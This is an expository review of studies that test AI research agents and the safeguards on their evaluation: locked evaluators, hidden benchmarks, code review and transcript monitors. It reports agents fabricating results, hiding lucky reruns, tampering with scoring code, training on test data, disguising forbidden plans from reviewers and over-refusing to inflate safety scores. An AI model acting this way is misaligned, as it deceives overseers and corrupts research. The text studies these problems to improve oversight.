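Based on the text alone, the review tool gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. These averages are weak evidence that the agent has caught up, because the tool barely separates good papers from bad ones. Human papers that ICLR accepted averaged 5.59, while those it rejected averaged 5.34. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. When the researchers sorted the tool's reviews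 into favorable and unfavorable, 52% of the rejected papers had received favorable reviews, which matches the AI Scientist reviewer's error rate for the same year.

ICLR's human reviewers separated the two groups by 1.52 points, compared with 0.25. The comparison favors the human reviewers because the conference had used their scores to make its decisions.

The table compares the two sets of scores and shows the share of papers with each problem that the researchers found.

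| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score, with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match its files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned work missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

All three scores fell when reviewers could see the files, and Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. The files may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed, and these reviewers scored no human papers for comparison.

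Human inspection is firmer evidence, since checking a paper's numbers against the results file takes little judgment. Zhang and colleagues identify three failure modes, of which fabrication is the most serious. Some papers gave numbers that differed from the experiment's output, described components that the code didn't contain, or cited work that doesn't exist. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when an experiment failed.

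Underpowered experiments were the most common failure for Codex. It typically used one small dataset, one model or one random seed when the question required several. Codex often honestly labeled such work a pilot study, but its conclusions still had little support. The third failure mode is a mismatch between plan and execution, such as a comparison that the agent planned but never ran. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per attempt, but finished fastest, in about four hours.

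More computing power didn't fix this. When the researchers reran Codex on eight newer GPUs instead of one older one, its average score with files fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

The text-only tool also scored Codex and Kimi Code higher in areas that need GPUs, such as computer vision, while the reviewers with access to the files scored them lower there. GPU experiments are harder to run correctly, but agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields. A loop that optimized the text-only score would therefore have moved toward the areas where its experiments were least reliable.

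### Rediscovering a human result

A human result on the same metric can be a more objective standard than a review. In InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye ran for the research group Epoch AI, agents had to invent a way to train a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the agents' gains with those of a recent paper by humans on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 hadn't seen the paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on.

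Fable 5 produced no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method slowed training considerably, so comparing methods at the same number of training steps gave it extra time. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

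The agents' own reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had used lucky reruns, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them, and the methods did little. Few of the individual statements were untrue, but a reader would have needed the logs to find out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both.

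Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent the method themselves. They still fell short of SDPO's result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the full paper. The agents therefore had trouble both finding the idea and implementing it.

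These are early results from a single task, and the standard is demanding. People wrote up SDPO because it worked, and a human team with the same budget might easily have found nothing. The 15% is therefore weak evidence of how agents compare with a typical group of researchers. The gap between the write-ups and the logs doesn't depend on this standard.

### Grades from the original authors

Many research questions have no agreed metric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, introduces the shadow evaluation for such questions. An agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't yet public and writes its own paper, which the original authors grade as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

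The team ran two such evaluations with Claude Opus 4.8. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the second was about how to detect that new data differs from the data a model for tabular data was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for reasoning, and GPU time for experiments. The team gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

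The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly, and then spent days documenting negative results. In the second project, the agent tried several ways to detect changes in the data and concluded that none could work. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

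Each agent could request a review from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. These reviews never recommended acceptance, but they usually gave a "weak reject", which was more lenient than the authors' grades. They raised many of the same criticisms as the authors, mixed with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments.

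The agents also consulted outside AI reviewers. The most lenient was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues found could barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers had been much more critical. An agent that can consult several reviewers can favor the most lenient one, much as it can favor the metric that makes its results look best.

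Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the self-review separates good papers from bad ones or rejects everything. It would have to accept some good papers before anyone could rely on it in a research loop.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant metric gaming, which they defined narrowly as deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported but marketable result. Some collaborators thought that settling so early on a negative result came close to gaming. In a survey beforehand, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected cherry-picked results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

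This seems to conflict with InnovationEval, where both models inflated their scores. One possible reason is that rerunning could raise a score in InnovationEval, while rerunning a study doesn't address a reviewer's objection to its design. Still, using written verdicts doesn't by itself prevent inflated results, since Arcadia's agents resubmitted the same blog post until a noisy judge gave it a better verdict.

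The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Such bias could explain a slightly low grade more easily than two clear rejections, especially since the criticisms were specific and the AI reviewers made many of the same ones.

### Blaming the scaffold

A more serious objection is that the failures came from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators said the scaffold might explain a failed run. A bug in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold used in the main runs, crashed the agents' sessions. The agent had to restart from its notes 14 times in one project and five times in the other, losing accumulated context each time.

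To test the objection, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. The agent again ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. It did find a dataset with a real shift, while the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The earlier agent had also spent its money too slowly, but this one spent too fast and used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

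The rerun makes the OpenClaw bug an unlikely explanation. A better scaffold might still help, because the researchers put less work into tuning this one, and running out of a fixed budget after two days is partly a planning problem that software could manage. They tried using Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold but had limited success, because the model made broad changes based on single examples. Pilot runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers, so reasoning effort clearly mattered.

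The choice of models limits what both studies can show. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic restricted Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its failure in InnovationEval may partly reflect that restriction. All the models in the main runs now have successors, so the grades are better evidence about how to check such systems than about what the newest ones can do.

### Speedups that outsiders couldn't reproduce

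Outside checks can be quick when anyone can repeat the measurement behind a claim. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that run basic operations on Nvidia's GPUs. The company reported that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

Users tested Sakana's published kernels within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, traced the problem to a bug in the code. He also noted that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have been a warning.

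An outside user found that Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels skip the check for correct output (Import AI, 2025). A kernel that doesn't have to compute the right answer can be extremely fast. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes an apology in which the company confirmed the exploit, said the system could find others, and promised to revise its paper. By then, the company had strengthened the evaluation code.

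The company's own evaluation had missed the flaw because the search and the final report relied on the same code. The outsiders needed only the kernels, a GPU and a different timing method to find it.

### When there is no score to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers alignment research, for which no such measurement exists. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The paper assumes that AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe to deploy. It argues that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, the result could be a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

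The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about how a model will behave after deployment. Researchers can't measure this directly, because letting a dangerous model act freely would defeat the purpose of testing it. They have to rely on proxies and judge how much each one means. If their judgment is flawed, some errors will go unnoticed, whoever does the research.

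Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors would be harder to notice than people's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

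Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share a hidden assumption. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all be invalid without it, the chance is at least one in 20. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share more such assumptions than human researchers do.

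Metrics can spread errors in the same way. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people defined the metric and agents optimized it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually define such metrics too, with flaws that are harder for people to spot. Each later study that optimizes such a metric would inherit its flaws, and agreement among those studies would look like confirmation.

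In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose mistakes of this kind. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the first practical failure could be a catastrophe, so correction might come too late.

The paper offers little direct evidence that undetected errors are common. Such evidence is hard to provide, because a documented error is one that somebody detected. The paper cites tests in which models cheated on impossible programming tasks or falsely claimed to have finished their work. These examples show that models can mislead, but people caught them. The shadow evaluations also show that experts can reject bad research without a numerical score. The argument therefore depends on a narrower class of tasks, on which even experts' judgment fails. The reviewers in those evaluations were, however, unusually well informed, because they had already worked on the same question for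 months.

Perhaps the best reply is that people can allow for errors they can't locate. Readers who know that AI-generated research is unreliable can give each study less weight, as people already do with sources they only partly trust. A million AI-written papers might then change a careful reader's mind no more than a few thousand human-written ones would. On this view, hidden errors are more likely to waste effort and leave decision-makers close to what they already believed than to make them falsely confident.

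Discounting AI-generated papers only works if readers know how much to discount them, and the ResearchArena results suggest that this is difficult. About 5% of one agent's papers and 77% of another's didn't match their own files, so a single discount for all AI-generated work would have been badly wrong for at least one of them. Auditing a random sample of each agent's papers would give a better estimate, but only of the errors auditors can recognize. Discounting each paper separately also wouldn't correct for an assumption the papers share, because many pieces of weak evidence for the same conclusion can still add up to strong confidence.

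## Trials of safeguards for the evaluation

Readers can discount research they don't trust, but they would need to do so less often if loops produced fewer false scores. Research teams have tried many ways to reduce false scores, from locking the scoring code to telling agents not to cheat. Several trials measured how much a safeguard helped and what drawbacks it had.

### Locking the evaluator

The agents that Atinafu and Cohen studied tried to change the scoring code in half of their runs. The researchers tested two defenses in the same experiments. One computes the score with a clean copy of the scoring code that the agent can't reach. The other stops the training program from reading the test data.

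Atinafu and Cohen began with a scripted attacker that always tried to rewrite the scoring code and to read the test data during training. Without defenses, both attacks succeeded in every run. Each defense blocked one attack completely and had no effect on the other, so only the combination blocked both.

When agents chose their own changes, locking the evaluator cut successful tampering from half of the runs to none. It also raised the median running time by 25–31%, because these agents ran many evaluations, each with extra checks. Blocking access to the test data added a few percent. In control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the two defenses together added only about 2%.

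The figure of one half may not hold for agents in general. Two agent designs each accounted for half of the runs, so the figure could result from one design always tampering and the other never doing so. The logs show no attempt by these agents to read the test data, but the logging could miss reads by other programs that the training code had started. The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control runs, but those runs used an agent that changes nothing, which is an easy case for the detectors.

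### Shortcuts that a locked evaluator can't block

A locked evaluator calculates the score correctly but can't detect how the agent got it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut that involves no tampering. Seven agents built prediction programs for three kinds of artificial data. Each agent had a training set, a public test set and an evaluator that it couldn't edit. The public test set included the answers, but the instructions allowed the agent to use them only through the evaluator.

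Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score and failed on a hidden test set. In one task, every row came from an identifiable source, such as one user of an app, and each user's results were higher or lower than the other data would predict. The same users appeared in the training set and the public test set, so an agent could look up a user's average instead of learning the general pattern. The hidden set contained only new users, whose averages the agent could not look up.

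Two language models judged that 57.1% of the runs involved reward hacking, including 82.5% of those in the task with recurring users. In the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the error of a typical hacked program was 1.005 higher on the hidden test set than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher for the other programs. The judges saw the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

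Instructions had much less effect. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against leakage, duplicated rows and overlapping sources. The rate of reward hacking was 54.0% in those runs and 60.2% in the others. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference. Its rate was 24.4 percentage points lower with the warning, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 8.3 points higher. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it. This made almost no difference, as the rate was 56.3% when agents did so and 55.6% when they didn't.

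For each of six of the seven agents, another judge found signs that the agent had recognized the problem in at least 88% of its hacked runs. "Reward hacking" may be too harsh a term for runs without the warning, since the agent's only stated aim was a high public score, and looking up known users makes sense if the same users will return. That reasoning doesn't apply to runs with the warning, where the hacking rate was still above half.

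### Penalties for training on the test

Hiding the test data is harder when the benchmark is public and the agent has internet access. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to improve a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each run had a target benchmark, such as a set of math or coding problems. The rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test data, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model.

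In early trials, one agent changed the evaluation code to inflate its scores, and another downloaded a model someone else had trained. The researchers responded with clearer instructions and a language-model judge that reads each run's code and data. If the judge finds a violation, the run receives the untrained model's score.

Agents often repeated the rules in their notes but didn't always follow them. In an extended evaluation, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it directly. Others pasted test questions into files labeled as synthetic data, or looked up which questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems, apparently to hide where they came from. It also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the benchmark,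 which could have been an honest mistake.

An agent can also stop following a rule during a long run. After about two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. Around the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. Software that blocked such requests would not have relied on the agent remembering the rule.

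Rank and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score, 23.2%, and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The raw flag counts also aren't comparable, because some of the other agents had only 28 runs.

The penalty removes the reward for any violation that the judge detects. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss some violations and flag runs that have none, but they don't estimate how often either error occurs.

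### Ten alignment failures and one combined score

In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues put many safeguards into one loop. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, which the researchers call alignment failures. These include deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's training).

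Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and send it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator tested the model on three to five sets of questions, mostly from different public benchmarks, and returned the scores but never the questions. The agents could see one another's methods and results. They proposed 1,601 methods in all.

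For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. To combine n benchmarks, the evaluator took the geometric mean of the shares closed on each, which multiplies the shares together and takes the nth root. In the following example, all three methods have the same ordinary average.

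| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 95% | 75% | 10% | 60% | 41% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

A method that does nothing for one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

The geometric mean magnifies noise in the lowest score. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each. Suppose the untrained model gets 100 of 200 right, and a method raises that to 103, which closes 3% of the gap. Three more correct answers, which could easily come from chance alone, would double that share to 6% and raise the geometric mean of three benchmarks by about a quarter.

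### Frozen papers and code review

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper that described its method, data and reasoning but contained no results. The system froze the paper and later posted it unchanged with the score, so the agent couldn't adjust its explanation to fit the outcome. This is similar to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans before they collect data. Someone could still pick the best of many frozen papers afterwards, but there would be a record of how many there were.

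A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code. It rejected any method that trained on benchmark data, on answers the agent had written, or on the output of a larger model. Another monitor compared the code with the frozen paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. The evaluator scored only the exact version of the code that had been approved. Such a review matters because the agents could search the web and the benchmarks were public, much as in PostTrainBench. Here, the review took place before the training run instead of after it.

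Chen and colleagues didn't run the loop without the frozen papers or the code review, so the study doesn't show how much either contributed.

### How well the methods generalized

Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which tested the same kind of failure in different circumstances. The agents' instructions never named this benchmark, and its data belonged to a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. The table shows how the circumstances differed and gives the scores that Chen and colleagues report for the best method on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing.

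| Failure | Gap closed | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new kind of jailbreak and a different grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people instead of letters and biographies |
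| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | New questions, with users who push back repeatedly |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods also kept their advantage when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For privacy and power seeking, the hidden data came from a benchmark that the agents had already optimized for, so success there is weaker evidence than success in a new setting.

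The researchers then used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge gives the model's worst behavior a score from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the winner's bias applies.

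### Optimizing a single benchmark

An experiment in the study's appendix tested whether combining benchmarks mattered. One team of agents worked on prompt injection but saw scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The full study's score would also have included two other benchmarks. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

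The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark. If the researchers had relied on that benchmark alone, they would have concluded that the method generalized well. A single hidden test can therefore miss narrow overfitting if it resembles the benchmark that the agents optimized.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and every team improved on its own benchmark. On tests a team had not seen, its winning method changed the average score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with some scores rising and others falling.

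A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

These results support using several benchmarks, but they cover only two of the ten failures. They also don't show how many benchmarks are enough, or whether agents could find a weakness that all the benchmarks share.

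### Which tests stayed independent

To choose a method for the Petri audit and the larger models, the researchers picked whichever of the leaderboard's leading methods had the highest hidden score. As they point out, this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. The resulting bias in that method's score is probably small. With three equally good candidates and 200 questions, the best hidden score would be at most about 3 percentage points too high on average. This choice doesn't affect the finding that the leaderboard's top methods beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks.

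The tests on larger models relied on the same hidden benchmarks that were used to pick the methods, so they aren't fully independent of that choice. They still add information because a larger model makes different mistakes. In the main experiments, only Petri played no part in choosing the winner.

For two failures, the researchers used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method. The results were less impressive than those on the leaderboard.

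| Method | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement that Petri detected in the audit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. One method with a slightly positive benchmark score left the model worse on deception than no training did. The benchmarks may stop measuring anything that matters beyond a certain point, or models this small may not be able to get much safer. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the gains may continue too slowly to show up in an audit of four methods.

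The audit is also not fully independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and its instructions were to provoke the same behavior that the benchmarks measured. A mistaken definition of deception would therefore affect both the audit and the benchmarks.

### A capability check with wide margins

Training that makes a model safer can also make it less useful. The evaluator therefore tested every model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 math problems and 200 instruction-following tasks. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these three sets lay entirely below the original model's.

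This rule is lenient. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the interval extends about 6 points either way, so the two intervals separate only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Testing the difference between the two scores directly would have caught a drop of about 9 points.

The winning methods seem to have used some of that room. All ten lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Any one drop could be chance, but ten out of ten is hard to dismiss, even though several of the failures used the same starting model. The winning method against reward hacking also lost 10 points on math. Anthropic's summary of the study therefore goes too far in saying that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The check ruled out a collapse in those abilities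 but couldn't establish that they were unchanged.

The agents also saw the verdict after every attempt, so they could adjust a method until it passed, which the human researchers could not do. For three of the seven failures the humans worked on, none of their ideas both passed the check and scored above zero.

### When the audit became the target

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

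Here, the agent optimized for Petri, the one measure that the main study had kept out of selection. The winner was selected by its Petri score, and the comparison with the released model rests on Petri alone. Anthropic also states that the winning data, just over 2,000 examples, was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training must address many problems besides these ten. The experiment shows that an agent can raise a Petri score quickly with little data. Finding out how much safer the model became would require a different audit that the agent had never optimized.

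The researchers guarded against some obvious ways to game Petri. Because a model that refuses everything looks very safe, they rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model did. They also rejected versions that more often recognized they were being tested, since such a model might behave well only during the audit.

The limit on refusals had a large effect in a related experiment, in which twelve agents spent a week trying to improve the Petri score of an open model with 32 billion parameters. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too much. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the limit, the loop would have more than doubled its score by producing a less helpful model.

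The winners barely met the limit. A second model with 72 billion parameters passed by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10 for unnecessary refusals. A search that keeps the highest score among passing candidates will tend to choose one that barely passes, and sometimes one that passes only by luck. Retesting the winner on new conversations would catch some of these cases.

### Cheating that got past the rules

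After the main runs, a monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for suspicious passages, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious transcript in full. They confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

Of the 39 attempts, 26 were lucky reruns, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became the winning method for any failure.

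None of the other safeguards addressed lucky reruns, because the code was legitimate, the paper matched it and the system could not tamper with the evaluator. Scoring each leading method several times and using the average would remove most of the incentive to rerun a method until it scores well by chance, but would require more computing.

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Researchers would have to plant known cheats in some transcripts to measure how much the monitor misses. The much higher rate in BAITBENCH isn't a fair comparison, because that study planted a shortcut in every task and left the public test answers where agents could read them.

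### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a much stricter evaluator in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Its results contain no noise, so the winner's bias doesn't apply. A valid proof is as valid on an agent's millionth attempt as on its first, and resubmitting a wrong proof doesn't help.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, is an example of this kind of evaluation. AI generated the mathematical arguments, which settle problems including two posed by Paul Erdős. People at OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

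A Lean file can still contain loopholes, because an author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes what the proof needs. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, the main files in OpenAI's release contain no placeholders or added axioms and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The release also lets anyone recheck the proofs with a separate program, Comparator. Tests like these are quick to run and leave little room for an agent to game the checker.

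The checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what people think it means. noze describes the statement as a translation that a person has to read, and notes that a mistake in it produces no error message, so the result is a true theorem about the wrong question.

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the formal version leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the checker will correctly accept a disproof. A loop that rewarded agents for settling famous problems would give full credit for that disproof.

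An agent that writes both the theorem statement and the proof sets its own metric, even though the proof checker is perfectly strict. It is safer to fix the statement first and have someone other than the agent review it. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems works roughly this way. Software verifies the solutions automatically, but a new problem must pass a careful review before it joins the benchmark. Reading a statement usually takes far less work than checking a long proof, so the checker greatly reduces the human judgment needed. People must still decide whether the theorem is new or worth proving.

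### Matching safeguards to failures

The table includes three safeguards from earlier sections: outside scoring on a fixed split, one-bit feedback and audits of logs and code.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Measured effect or cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked evaluator | Changes to the scoring code | Tampering fell from half of runs to none; 25–31% more running time | Leaked test data, shortcuts in the data |
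| Blocked access to test data | Training on the test | Stopped every scripted attempt; a few percent more running time | Changes to the scoring code |
| Outside scoring on a fixed split | Bugs and inconsistencies in the agent's own scoring | Agent kept improving for 72 hours | A metric that misses the purpose |
| One-bit feedback | Overfitting through repeated scores | Results at least as good as with exact scores | Shortcuts that also work on new data |
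| Several benchmarks with a geometric mean | Overfitting to one benchmark | Not isolated; methods tuned on one benchmark mostly failed on others | Flaws that all the benchmarks share |
| Hidden benchmark | Gains that disappear in new circumstances | Top methods beat the untrained model in 10 of 10 cases | A hidden test that resembles the scored one, or that helps pick the winner |
| Limits on side effects | Higher scores at the expense of other abilities | Lowered one winning score from 48.0 to 21.6 | Losses too small to detect, winners that barely pass |
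| Frozen method papers | Explanations invented after the result | Not measured | Picking the best of many papers |
| Code review before training | Forbidden data or methods | Not measured separately | Disguised plans, lucky reruns |
| Penalty for flagged runs | Rewards for contamination | Flagged runs got the untrained model's score | Violations the judge misses |
| Audit of logs and code | Problems that the paper doesn't reveal | Accuracy rose from 51% to 74% | Many missed problems and false alarms |
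| Monitoring of transcripts | Lucky reruns and deliberate cheating | Confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods | Cheating that leaves no trace in the reasoning |
| Instructions not to cheat | Deliberate shortcuts | Reward hacking fell from 60.2% to 54.0% | Most of the shortcuts |
| Proof checker | Invalid proofs | Rejects any proof with an invalid step | A formal statement that means something else |

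## Outside measurement inside AI laboratories

AI companies increasingly use research agents to develop their next models and want to know how much the agents speed up the work. No single score measures that. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose a set of figures, calculated them from its own records and published them. A few outsiders have made their own measurements, and some have gained access to the companies' internal data. Most of that access is only weeks or months old.

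### The companies' own figures

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", its term for software that can do well-specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set and defined this goal, took the measurements and graded the result. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

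| Company | Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | Agents' running time |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily AI use | Over $600 | Tokens at the prices customers pay |
| OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since January 2025 | Internal records |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Internal records |
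| Anthropic | Output with AI compared with no AI | About 4 times | Median estimate of 130 staff |
| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% | Claude's verdicts on work sessions |
| Anthropic | Speedup of a small training program | About 52 times | Fixed internal test |
| Anthropic | Better next step than the researcher's | 64% | Claude's verdicts on 129 chosen moments |

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every person at work comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock. A slower agent would raise this figure without doing more work. Spending has a similar weakness, because it rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed a jump in spending per researcher in late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released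 as GPT-6 Astra. The number of experiments also depends on computing power, which OpenAI notes has grown significantly since 2025.

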